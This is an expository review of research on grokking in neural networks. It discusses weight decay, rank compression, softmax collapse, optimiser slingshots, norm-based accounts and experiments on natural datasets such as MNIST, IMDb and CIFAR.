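According to the theory, a network trained near the critical dataset size can end up using a mixture of both circuits and reach only middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended in this state, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and they suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would do the same with more training.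 *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) also reported semi-grokking and found that the critical size depends on the model. A network with 64 hidden features had a critical size of about 3,000 examples, while one with 32 needed 4,000 to reach similar accuracy.

The theory does not explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn, so it cannot predict how long the delay will last. It also relies on weight decay, although networks can grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits in those cases, but they did not test this.

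### Compressibility and rank

Efficiency is one sense in which the generalising solution is simpler. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured simplicity by how far they could compress a network's weights. Most of the detail in trained weights is random noise left over from initialisation and training, so ordinary file compression hardly shrinks them. To remove this noise, they rounded the weights and replaced each weight matrix with one of lower rank, going as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount. They then compressed the result with bzip2, a standard compression program, and used the file size as the measure of the network's complexity.

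DeMoss and colleagues measured the complexity of transformers learning arithmetic modulo 113. Complexity rose while the networks memorised the training data, then fell as they generalised. Without weight decay or other regularisation, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised. They conclude that the fall in complexity is the central mechanism of grokking.

The comparison by DeMoss and colleagues does not establish that networks generalise because their weights become easier to compress. The compressibility could instead result from generalisation, or regularisation could produce it while also removing the memorised answers. DeMoss and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on high rank, and these grokked. But these networks also used weight decay, and other networks grokked with weight decay but without the rank penalty.

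Mehendale and Chopra tried to separate cause from effect for one kind of simplicity, the effective rank of a weight matrix. This is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the ith singular value divided by the sum of all of them. A matrix with ten equal singular values and no others has effective rank 10. Their transformers fitted the training pairs for addition modulo 97 within 250 steps, but reached 95% test accuracy, which they call the onset, anywhere between 6,500 and 21,000 steps. The fall in rank of the matrix feeding the hidden neurons was steepest about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset was early or late.

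This rules out the idea that rank falls simply because the network has fitted its data. The 900 steps are weaker evidence against rank as a cause, because the onset comes near the end of the rise in test accuracy. Rank typically began to fall about 1,900 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was around 34%. In these transformers, compression and generalisation largely overlapped in time.

In a more direct test, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of the embedding matrix from the start. This matrix turns each number into its features, and they capped its rank by writing it as a product of two narrower matrices. The finished solution needed only about eight directions in the embedding matrix.

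| Cap on embedding rank | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|
| None, but still written as a product | 5 of 5 |
| 32 | 1 of 5 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 0 of 5 |

The rank caps stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking within the training budget, even though most of the caps left ample room for the final solution. The odd result at rank 24 shows how noisy five runs per setting can be, but these runs give no evidence that low rank helps a network grok.

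The uncapped product in the first row is the proper control for low rank, because writing a matrix as a product changes how it trains even without a cap on the rank. In a two-layer network, the uncapped product cut the time to grok from about 12,500 steps to 1,700. With the rank capped at 32, the time was 4,100 steps. The cap therefore more than doubled the time to grok, although low rank seems to speed up grokking threefold when compared with the ordinary network.

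Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. Capping the rank shows only that low rank from the start does not help. A network might still need many directions while it searches and then have to lose them before it can generalise. This is unlikely to be a general rule, because the two-layer network reached 95% test accuracy at about step 12,600, when its effective rank was still near its peak of 116 out of 128. Its rank did not start to fall noticeably until about step 19,000.

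The choice of measure can also make a network appear to have become simpler when it has not. In the same two-layer network, the number of directions needed to preserve 99% of test accuracy fell from 110 to 65 soon after the onset, but the number needed to keep the output scores within 10% stayed at 122. The network's function had not become simpler. The gap between the scores of right and wrong answers had grown, so cruder approximations still ranked the right answers first.

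When compression appears to happen also depends on what is measured. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the embedding's effective rank at grokking can be three to five times its eventual value, so a measurement taken then does not reliably describe the final solution. By contrast, *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) tracked the activity of hidden neurons instead of the weights, and found that its effective dimension had halved long before the network generalised. The order in which compression and grokking appear therefore cannot alone show which causes the other.

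### Knowing the rule in advance

To calculate restricted and excluded loss, researchers must know that the task is modular addition, so that Fourier waves are the right way to divide up the scores, and which frequencies this particular network will end up using. Nanda and colleagues learned the frequencies only from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, says researchers usually work out the final mechanism first, then measure it at earlier checkpoints. They can use this method to reconstruct a training run, but not to forecast one. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to one task and that they have no general criterion for when the transition will come.

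Some measures can be computed without knowing the task's rule. The compressed size used by DeMoss and colleagues and the count of active neurons used by Merrill and colleagues require only the network and its training data. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes further measures that reveal hidden progress on sparse parity, modular addition and other group operations without any analysis of the task, but acknowledges that they are harder to interpret.

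A measure that rises before grokking may also rise in networks that never grok. Mehendale and Chopra tested how closely a network's weights resemble single waves, a measure that requires no labels. It rose before the onset of grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked. It also rose in all seven transformers that never grokked, and in all five two-layer networks trained on random answers, which follow no rule.

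## Experiments that change one suspected cause at a time

Measurements from a single run show what accompanies grokking. To find its causes, researchers train networks that differ in one respect and see which ones grok. Each result holds only for its own set-up, and much of the disagreement about grokking comes from applying results to set-ups where they fail.

### Limited data

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. In one version, every training step used newly drawn pairs. There are ten billion possible pairs, so pairs almost never repeated, and training loss and test loss fell together. In the other version, the network trained on the same 700 pairs throughout, and it grokked. On two other tasks, transformers also grokked when trained on 512 fixed examples but not when trained on fresh ones.

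The first version was trained on fresh examples, so it had no fixed training set to overfit and could not grok. Its loss still dropped abruptly several times, and these drops corresponded to the separate digits of the answer. Limited data therefore explains the gap between training and test performance, but sudden learning can occur even when data is not limited.

Too little data also prevents grokking. On addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues observed grokking with 30–50% of the pairs in training. With 60% or more, the network generalised immediately, and with 20% or less it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With modulus 401, they found no grokking at any share they tried. The network generalised immediately at 20% and 30%, and did not generalise at 5% or 10%. The range of training shares that produces a delay can evidently be narrow enough to miss.

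The share of possible examples used for training is a poor basis for comparing tasks. The 700 pairs of five-digit numbers in the training set are less than a ten-millionth of all possible pairs, but each digit position has only 100 possible pairs of digits, so each digit pair appears about seven times in each position.

How easily a network can memorise its examples also affects grokking. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained a network on addition modulo 113 and replaced the usual 113-entry one-hot vector for each number with a random string of 14 bits. This made memorising harder, and training and test accuracy rose together without any regularisation. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, made memorising easier by adding inputs that carried only irrelevant information, and this induced grokking on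 algorithmic tasks.

### Uneven sampling

Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues argue in *Grokking Explained* (2025) that small training sets lead to grokking only because their composition differs from that of the test set. They built artificial data with four classes, each made up of two clusters of points, with all eight clusters equally far apart. They then thinned some clusters to a fraction f of the size of the others, keeping the total number of training examples fixed. With 2,000 examples, f = 0.2 and one thinned cluster per class, each thinned cluster has 84 examples and each of the others has 416.

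With the chosen clusters removed completely, test accuracy stayed on a plateau. With f = 0.2 and the same total number of examples, the network grokked. Even f = 0.01 was enough to produce grokking, and strong imbalances produced it with training sets of 4,000 and 5,000 examples. The networks classified the few rare examples correctly during training, but test accuracy improved much later.

Only the mix of examples changed in this comparison, so it shows that an under-represented subgroup can produce a delay. It does not show that such a mismatch is the general cause of grokking. Every run started from weights eight times the usual size and used a weight decay of 0.0001, a combination that can produce a delay by itself. Small training sets with evenly sampled clusters also led to grokking, which Carvalho and colleagues attribute to chance differences between a small sample and its source.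 But every finite sample differs somewhat from its source, so the claim is very hard to refute in this broad form.

### Weight decay

Nanda and colleagues call regularisation necessary for grokking. Their one-layer transformer never grokked on addition modulo 113 when they removed weight decay. The excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the Fourier circuit never formed. Replacing weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, still produced grokking in all three runs at a dropout rate of 0.2 and all three at 0.5. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values did not work, although Notsawo and colleagues later obtained grokking with one in a different set-up.

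*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* also found that weight decay was the dominant influence and that only a narrow range of values was useful. Five networks of equal width grokked at about the same typical weight size, 0.022. The weights shrank to that size 6.9 times as fast with the GELU activation function as with ReLU. This fits the idea that the weights must shrink before the network can generalise, at least in networks of that kind.

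*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) provides the clearest counterexample to the claim that grokking requires weight decay. Gromov trained a two-layer network with squared activation on 49% of an addition table, using squared error, plain full-batch gradient descent and no regularisation. The network still grokked. Its test loss peaked just before accuracy rose, and its weight norms began to grow at that point instead of falling. Adding regularisation or using an adaptive optimiser made grokking happen sooner and with less data.

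The choice of loss explains much of the conflict. Squared error penalises scores that overshoot their targets, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores grow. If there are two possible answers and the right one scores 2 higher, doubling both scores lowers the cross-entropy from 0.127 to 0.018 without changing the prediction.

Prieto and colleagues found that, without regularisation, shallow networks trained on squared error generalised, but deeper networks trained on squared error and networks trained with cross-entropy did not. They also multiplied the outputs by a constant, as Kumar and colleagues had done. This changed the delay in networks that generalised anyway, but no value of the constant made the others generalise.

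*To grok or not to grok* (2023) found that two-layer ReLU networks need more regularisation to grok than networks with squared activation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that in a ReLU network trained with the Adam optimiser, grokking also depends on whether the weight decay term is added to the gradient before Adam rescales it.

### Arithmetic precision

The original division run still needs an explanation, because it grokked with cross-entropy and no weight decay, which the transformer of Nanda and colleagues did not. The amount of data may account for part of the difference, since the division run trained on half of the table and theirs on 30%. Prieto and colleagues add another factor, rounding errors. (Bertolotti and Cazzola's survey credits this work to Beck and colleagues by mistake.)

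A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. The probability of answer c is

e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k),

where z_c is the score of c and the sum runs over all possible answers. Computers often store such numbers in a format called float32, which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the right one scores 25 more than each of the others. Dividing everything by the right answer's term leaves

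1 + 112 · e^(−25) ≈ 1.0000000016.

Rounding to float32 makes the computed probability of the right answer exactly 1 and the computed loss zero, although the true loss is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. The gradient with respect to the right answer's score equals that answer's probability minus 1, so it is also zero.

Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Tiny gradients still reach the scores of the wrong answers, but they are not enough to continue learning. When the researchers cut off the gradients of the right answers in a network that was already generalising, it stopped improving.

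They then trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without regularisation. With a large enough training set, test accuracy began to rise but stopped rising when collapse began. Calculating the softmax in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. When they trained on only 40% of the addition table, collapse came before test accuracy began to rise, and float64 did not help.

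Their main remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax formula with

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0.

If the right answer scores 25 and the other 112 score −25, softmax gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1, even in float64. StableMax gives it 86%, which leaves a loss of 0.15 and a usable gradient. With StableMax in place of softmax, a network trained on 40% of the table grokked without regularisation. Its weight norm increased substantially as it grokked, which is further evidence that grokking does not require a falling norm.

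StableMax restores generalisation but does not remove the delay before it. To explain the delay, Prieto and colleagues examined the direction of the weight updates. They use the term naïve loss minimisation for updates that lower the loss only by enlarging the weights along their current direction. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction rose as high as 0.9, where 1 means identical directions.

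A second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights w:

w → w − η [g − ((w · g)/(w · w)) w].

For weights (3, 4) and gradient (−1, −2), an ordinary step moves the weights along (1, 2), which lengthens the weight vector. The ⊥Grad step moves them along (−0.32, 0.24), at right angles to their current direction. A transformer trained with ⊥Grad on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without overfitting first. In a separate comparison on addition, ⊥Grad was faster than the best setting of weight decay.

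These experiments give strong evidence that growing scores cause much of the delay in cross-entropy networks, but weaker evidence that rounding errors prevent grokking. Switching from float32 to float64 changes only the arithmetic, and it gave a partial improvement. StableMax also changes the loss function, so that the gradient shrinks much more slowly as the scores grow. With better arithmetic alone, a classifier might still take impractically long to generalise, as in the run by Lyu and colleagues, which generalised without weight decay only after a simulated time of more than 10¹⁰⁰.

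Prieto and colleagues go further and suggest that gradient descent leads to grokking unless softmax collapse stops it. Their own results with deeper networks trained with squared error are evidence against this, because those networks failed to generalise without regularisation even though squared error needs no softmax.

### The optimiser

A side effect of the optimiser may also substitute for weight decay. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with Adam and no weight decay. After the network had fitted its training data, it went through repeated cycles in which the norm of its last layer grew rapidly, the training loss spiked, and the norm levelled off. The internal features changed little while the norm was growing. They changed rapidly when the growth stopped, which is also when test accuracy typically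 rose.

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size plus a small constant, ε. In a simplified version without the running average, the step is

η · g / (|g| + ε).

For a gradient of 10⁻⁷, the step is 0.91η if ε is 10⁻⁸ but only 0.01η if ε is 10⁻⁵, so with a small ε even tiny gradients produce almost full-sized steps. On a quadratic loss, the simplified rule always converges if the curvature is below 2ε/η. At a learning rate of 0.001, that limit is 0.00002 for the smaller ε and 0.02 for the larger. Thilak and colleagues suggest that training becomes unstable when the curvature grows too large, and they observed brief peaks in curvature at the expected times.

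One experiment tested the connection between slingshots and grokking by varying ε. Smaller values produced more slingshots and earlier grokking. At ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum produced neither slingshots nor grokking in 1.5 million steps at any of the three learning rates tested.

Changing ε does not isolate the effect of slingshots, however, because a larger ε also shrinks every update once the gradients become tiny. It could therefore stop late learning even if the spikes had no benefit. Prieto and colleagues found that too large an ε could stop learning before softmax collapse did.

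Several experiments show that slingshots are unnecessary in other settings. Nanda and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers that grokked with weight decay and no slingshots, and Gromov obtained grokking with plain gradient descent, which does not use Adam's rescaling. Thilak and colleagues reached similar test accuracy without clear slingshots by using weight decay or by fixing the size of the last layer's weights and inputs. They suspect that preventing uncontrolled growth of the norm is what matters.

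Slingshots and softmax collapse may be connected. Prieto and colleagues propose that when collapse sets some gradients to zero, Adam's running estimate of their size shrinks. The next nonzero gradient then causes a very large step, which can move the network out of collapse. In support of this, Nanda and colleagues induced slingshots in a one-layer transformer by lowering the precision of the loss calculation. The proposal would explain how a transformer such as the one in the division run can grok without weight decay, but Prieto and colleagues leave it as an open question.

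### The neural network itself

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, removed the neural network and gradient descent altogether. They used a recursive feature machine, which adds feature learning to a kernel method. It measures the similarity of two inputs x and x′ with a kernel such as

k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²,

where the matrix M determines how much each combination of inputs counts. M starts as the identity matrix, and each iteration has three steps:

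1. Solve for the predictor that fits the training data exactly with the current M.
2. Calculate how sensitive the predictor's outputs are to each input, multiply these sensitivities in pairs, and average the products over the training data to obtain a matrix G.
3. Replace M with the square root of G.

If a predictor's output were 3x₁ regardless of x₂, G would have a 9 in the entry for x₁ and zeros elsewhere. The new M would have a 3 in that entry and zeros elsewhere, so the next predictor would not depend on x₂.

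On arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero at every iteration. For the first eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss hardly changed. Test accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. The matrix M, however, changed steadily from the start, and blocks of it approached a circulant pattern, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. The answers in an addition table follow a similar pattern.

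Mallinar and colleagues also tested whether the circulant pattern is enough for generalisation. When they transformed the inputs with a random matrix that had this pattern, an ordinary kernel method generalised without learning any features. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but had not reached it after 3,000 epochs on ordinary inputs. This is direct evidence that finding suitable features is the hard part of the task.

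Mohamadi and colleagues' lower bound for kernel methods does not rule out this result, because the recursive feature machine keeps changing its measure of similarity.

Mallinar and colleagues argue that no general explanation of grokking can depend on weight norms, circuit efficiency or a move from lazy to rich training. They are right that grokking can occur without shrinking neural weights or an initial period of fixed features. But their method still favors small norms. When many predictors fit the data exactly, solving the kernel equations selects the one with the smallest norm, as measured by the kernel. Their experiment also cannot show what causes the delay in neural networks, where weight decay may still be responsible.

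Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, where it occurred in both classification and regression. A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples, and training adjusts how that similarity is measured. They propose that grokking can occur in any model whose search for a solution depends on both error and complexity. This account is broader than one based on weight decay, but predicting when grokking will occur requires a suitable measure of complexity for each model.

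### Which factors matter in which settings

Of these factors, only a fixed training set is necessary in every setting, because there is no delay to measure without one. Several are sufficient when the rest of the set-up is right.

| Effect | Factor | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient to produce grokking | Training on 700 fixed pairs instead of fresh ones | Five-digit addition, one-layer transformer with weight decay |
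| Sufficient to produce grokking | Adding a few examples of a missing cluster | Four artificial classes, enlarged initial weights and weak weight decay |
| Sufficient to produce grokking | Weight decay or dropout | Addition modulo 113, one-layer transformer with cross-entropy |
| Sufficient to produce grokking | StableMax instead of softmax | Addition modulo 113, two hidden layers, no regularisation |
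| Changes only the delay | Output scale | Shallow networks with squared error that generalise anyway |
| Shortens the delay and reduces the data needed | Regularisation or an adaptive optimiser | Modular addition, two-layer network with squared error |
| Removes the delay | ⊥Grad | Subtraction modulo 113, transformer with cross-entropy |
| Unnecessary | Weight decay | Modular addition, two-layer network with squared error |
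| Unnecessary | A falling weight norm | Addition modulo 113, two hidden layers with StableMax |
| Unnecessary | Slingshots | Addition modulo 113, one-layer transformer with weight decay |
| Unnecessary | A neural network, gradient descent and a training loss above zero | Arithmetic modulo 61, recursive feature machine |

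## Experiments that produce grokking on natural datasets

Photographs, film reviews and tissue samples follow no known exact rule, so researchers cannot check whether a network trained on them has learned a known solution, such as the Fourier circuit. They can still measure the grokking delay. There is strong evidence that researchers can induce grokking on natural data, but much less evidence that it occurs there unprompted or that it has the same cause as on synthetic tasks.

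### Loss as a function of weight norm

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, text and molecules, guided by an account of how loss depends on weight norm. They trained networks at many fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm constant, and recorded the final training and test loss. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero beyond a certain point. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum in a middle range that they call the Goldilocks zone. They call the combination the LU mechanism.

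A network that starts far above the zone quickly finds nearby weights that fit the training data. The gradient then almost vanishes, and weight decay γ slowly shrinks the norm, as in the proofs of Lyu and colleagues. The norm reaches the zone at

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Here w₀ is the starting norm, w_c is the norm in the zone, and t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If w₀ is nine times w_c and the learning rate is 0.001, the wait is about 22,000 steps for γ = 0.1 and 2,200 for γ = 1. A network that starts at or below the zone has no wait. Liu and colleagues think this is why grokking is rare in practice, since the norm of standard initial weights is usually no larger than w_c.

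Liu and colleagues first checked the account on generated data, training one small network to copy another from 100 examples. At half the standard initial scale, the trained network generalised quickly whatever the weight decay. At twice the standard scale, it never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and sooner with a lot. They acknowledge that the U shape is an empirical regularity, and they do not prove that every task has one.

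### Digits, film reviews and molecules

To induce grokking on natural datasets, Liu and colleagues discarded most of the training data and enlarged the initial weights, both of which are unusual choices.

| Task | Training examples used | Initial weights | Late improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, squared error | 1,000 of 60,000 | 9 times standard in the tests of weight decay | Test accuracy rises long after the fit |
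| MNIST digits, cross-entropy | 200 of 60,000 | 100 times standard | Test accuracy rises from 30–40% to about 75% |
| IMDb film reviews, positive or negative | 1,000 of 50,000 | 6 times standard | Fit within 100 steps, test accuracy starts to rise at about 1,000 |
| QM9 molecules, polarisability | 200 of about 134,000 | 3 times standard | Sharp drop in test loss at about 10,000 steps |

The clearest result comes from the digit experiment with squared error, where the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay between 0.1 and 1, as the formula predicts. With less weight decay, the network generalised sooner than predicted, so something other than weight decay must also have helped. The delay did not appear with standard initial weights, and larger training sets shortened or removed it even when the initial weights were enlarged.

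Enlarging the weights changes the network's outputs as well as the weight norm. Ignoring biases, multiplying every weight in this three-layer ReLU network by 9 multiplies its output by 9³, or 729. The network therefore starts with huge random outputs, which training must cancel on the 1,000 training images but can leave in place on others. This resembles the ridge example, in which the delay is the time training takes to remove the effect of a bad starting point. Large initial weights also push a network into the lazy regime. These explanations and the norm account all predict a delay, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

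Grokking on digits is weaker and harder to obtain with cross-entropy. Test accuracy was well above chance before its plateau, and the model still misclassified a quarter of the test images at the end. Jiang and colleagues also needed training sets of only 200 images to obtain grokking with this loss. In their runs, the computed training loss was exactly zero, so weight decay alone caused the late improvement.

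The film-review network was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. It improved less abruptly than the digit network. The run that grokked used a weight decay of 1, while the run with standard initial weights used none, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the initial weights. With the full set of reviews, training and test error followed similar U-shaped curves as the weight norm varied, so there was no range of norms where the network fit the training data but failed on new reviews.

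The molecule runs used no weight decay, so the formula predicts an infinite wait before the network improves. The network with enlarged weights improved anyway. Liu and colleagues infer that training itself must have some regularising effect, but they do not identify it.

### Removing the delay from modular addition

The account also has to explain why addition modulo p produces grokking from standard initial weights. Liu and colleagues argue that with well-organised number features, the rest of the network has about p cases of addition to learn, compared with about p² with random features. It therefore needs a smaller weight norm when the features are well organised, so an initial norm that suits random features is too large once the network has found good ones.

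Classifying MNIST digits depends much less on learned features than modular addition does. Liu and colleagues blended each MNIST image with an ideal version whose pixels all held the value of the correct digit. When trained on all 60,000 images, the network had almost the same training and test loss whatever the blend. Raw pixels are already a good enough starting point for high test accuracy. In modular addition, the quality of the features determines whether test accuracy is at chance or at 100%.

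They then tried to remove grokking from addition modulo 113. When a one-layer transformer was trained normally, its weight norm peaked during overfitting and fell below its initial value as the model generalised. When they started the weights at 0.8 times the standard size and held the norm there, training and test accuracy rose at almost the same time.

This is good evidence that controlling the norm can remove the delay on modular addition, but it is weaker evidence for the LU mechanism. Holding the norm constant also stops the network from lowering its cross-entropy by enlarging its weights, and Prieto and colleagues later identified this weight growth as a source of delay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) has since provided further support for the mechanism on synthetic data. It found that in networks of about 12,000 weights, the share of runs that grokked first rose and then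 fell as weight decay increased, as the mechanism predicts.

### Grokking while the norm grows

In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) challenged the norm account. The set-up resembled that of Liu and colleagues, with 1,000 MNIST images, initial weights eight times the standard size and a weight decay of 0.01. Golechha subtracted a multiple δ of the sum of squared weights from the loss, which rewards larger weights. With δ set by hand to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the norm kept growing, but test accuracy still rose late.

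Such a small reward can matter because Adam enlarges tiny gradients, as it did in the slingshot experiments. The reward contributes a gradient of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times each weight. Once the other gradients have vanished, Adam with its usual ε of 10⁻⁸ turns this into a step of about 0.04 × learning rate × weight. Weight decay shrinks the weight by only 0.01 × learning rate × weight, so the weights grow.

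Grokking on digits therefore does not require the weight norm to fall, and neither does grokking on modular addition. Bertolotti and Cazzola list the digits result among the findings that contradict the LU mechanism. But the experiment does not support Golechha's conclusion that large initial weights are not a cause of grokking. Both runs started with weights eight times the standard size, so the comparison did not test the effect of initial size.

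The norm also cannot determine test performance by itself, because networks with different norms can make identical predictions, as in the earlier example with output w₁w₂x. The norm can be a useful guide only among networks trained with the same procedure.

As replacements for the norm, Golechha proposed three progress measures:

- Activation sparsity is the share of neuron outputs below a small threshold. It levelled off just before test accuracy rose.
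- Absolute weight entropy is −Σ|w| ln|w|, summed over the weights of a layer. It fell sharply during generalisation in both runs.
- Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the predicted probabilities change when a random 10% of a layer's weights are set to zero. A low value means that the predictions are robust to this damage.

All three can be computed without knowing a rule behind the data, so they can be used on photographs. Golechha also tracked them on film reviews, again in the set-up of Liu and colleagues. But the weight entropy is hard to interpret, because the weights do not add up to 1 as probabilities do. A weight of 0.1 contributes 0.23 to it, a weight of 0.37 contributes 0.37, and a weight of 1 contributes nothing. The entropy can fall when weights shrink towards 0 or when they grow towards 1, so its fall in Golechha's two runs may reflect different changes in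 the weights.

Adding dropout at a rate of 0.3 removed the delay. Grokking on digits can therefore depend on leaving out this common form of regularisation, as well as on enlarged weights and a small training set.

### A collapse after grokking

Most of these experiments stopped once test accuracy had risen. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained the same kind of digit network for ten million steps, or two million passes through the training set. They again used 1,000 images and weights eight times the standard size, but no weight decay. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million. It then fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed perfect, which Prakash and Martin call anti-grokking.

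The norm grew throughout, which confirms that grokking on digits needs neither weight decay nor a falling norm. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell only slightly after its peak and then stayed level. The training set never changed, so the collapse also differs from ungrokking, in which a network stops generalizing after researchers remove some of its training examples.

In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) reported a similar collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition. Their abstract describes test accuracy as falling "back to chance" in both cases, but accuracy in their digit run fell only to 50%, and chance for ten digits is 10%.

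Golechha's measures did not detect the collapse. Weight entropy fell sharply as the network got worse, although a sharp fall was supposed to signal generalisation. Sparsity kept rising, as it had while the network improved, and circuit complexity stayed low. The measures tracked test performance in the shorter runs only because the network never got worse in those runs.

Prakash and Martin propose a different warning sign, which they call a correlation trap. They randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and multiply the shuffled matrix by its own transpose. For well-behaved weights, random matrix theory gives an upper edge for the eigenvalues of this product. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue far above that edge, and it means that the values of the weights are themselves unusual, for example because their average has shifted. Prakash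 and Martin found no traps at peak test accuracy and an average of 7.5 in the first layer after the collapse.

Traps alone do not explain the collapse, because the first layer also had two of them in the run with weight decay, where accuracy hardly fell. Their second signal is an exponent α, which describes how quickly the largest eigenvalues of the unshuffled matrix become rarer as they increase in size. Their theory predicts that networks generalise best near α = 2. In the digit network, α averaged 2.9 at the end of the grokking phase and 1.1 after the collapse, so the direction of change fits the theory better than the exact values do.

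### Late resistance to adversarial inputs

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, used standard initial weights and changed the test instead. They measured accuracy on adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to mislead the network. Their method moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, repeats this 10 times (100 for digits), and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. They made new adversarial versions of the test images during training to target each network's current weights.

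Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack makes the most harmful small change it can find to each one. Suppose a linear classifier gives a correctly classified colour image a score of 0.5, and any positive score counts as correct. An image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each has a weight of size 0.01, changing every value by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.92, to −0.42. The classifier then gets the altered image wrong, although its ordinary test accuracy, which is measured on unaltered images, has not changed.

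A ResNet18 image network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs began to resist adversarial attacks after about 10,000 steps. By 200,000 steps, its adversarial accuracy nearly matched its ordinary test accuracy, which had levelled off much earlier. Humayun and colleagues found similar delays on CIFAR-100, Imagenette photographs and 1,000 MNIST digits. They call this delayed robustness, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows it again on MNIST in a network with residual connections.

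The finding matters because it means a network can keep improving after its training and test accuracy have levelled off. But it isn't grokking in the sense of the 2022 experiment, where the delay was between fitting the training data and generalising to more data of the same kind. Here the network generalised early to ordinary test images, and the delay was in generalising to adversarial images, which were not in its training set.

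The claim that the delay always occurs is also too strong. The CIFAR and Imagenette networks used no weight decay, and all the networks that showed the delay lacked batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to their CIFAR-10 networks, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. The networks that showed the delay therefore had standard initialisation but not standard regularisation.

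To explain the delay, Humayun and colleagues measured what they call local complexity. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a different linear function in each. Local complexity is the number of neurons that switch on or off within a small neighbourhood of an image, which indicates how densely the region boundaries are packed there. It typically fell early in training, rose while the network fitted its data, and fell again before robustness improved. During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the images and towards the places where the predicted class changes. The network then responds more smoothly around each image, which plausibly makes it more robust to small alterations. Humayun and colleagues do not know why the boundaries move so late.

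### Grokking without enlarged weights

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. It attributes the successes on other kinds of data to greatly enlarged initial weights, which is a fair description of the experiments on digits, reviews and molecules.

Pomarico, Monaco and colleagues (2025) report a possible exception in *Grokking as an entanglement transition in tensor network machine learning*. Their model was a tensor network, a type of model from quantum physics made of a chain of small arrays. It started from ordinary Gaussian random values and trained on squared error with no penalty on its size. In one task, it learned to tell dresses from sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs. Its performance on the test images jumped after about 60 passes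 through the training data and reached 88% after 100. Pomarico and colleagues also report late transitions when the model separated liver tumours from normal tissue by the activity of selected groups of genes.

Pomarico and colleagues altered the clothing data heavily. They kept 1% of the images, shrank them from 28 × 28 pixels to 6 × 6, and used half of them for testing. For dresses and sneakers, this leaves about 60 images for training and 60 for testing, so each test image accounts for 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. Their model also differs greatly from an ordinary neural network. The result is a reason to look for unprompted grokking in small scientific datasets, but it does not establish that ordinary networks grok on ordinary image collections.

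Results on simulated physics data suggest the opposite. The Ising model describes a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, so its states look like black-and-white images. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) found no grokking in a standard network with default initial weights and no weight decay. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), a convolutional network trained on 300 such images with weight decay grokked when its initial weights were large and learned without the delay when they were smaller. Most runs reached similar final accuracy with or without grokking.

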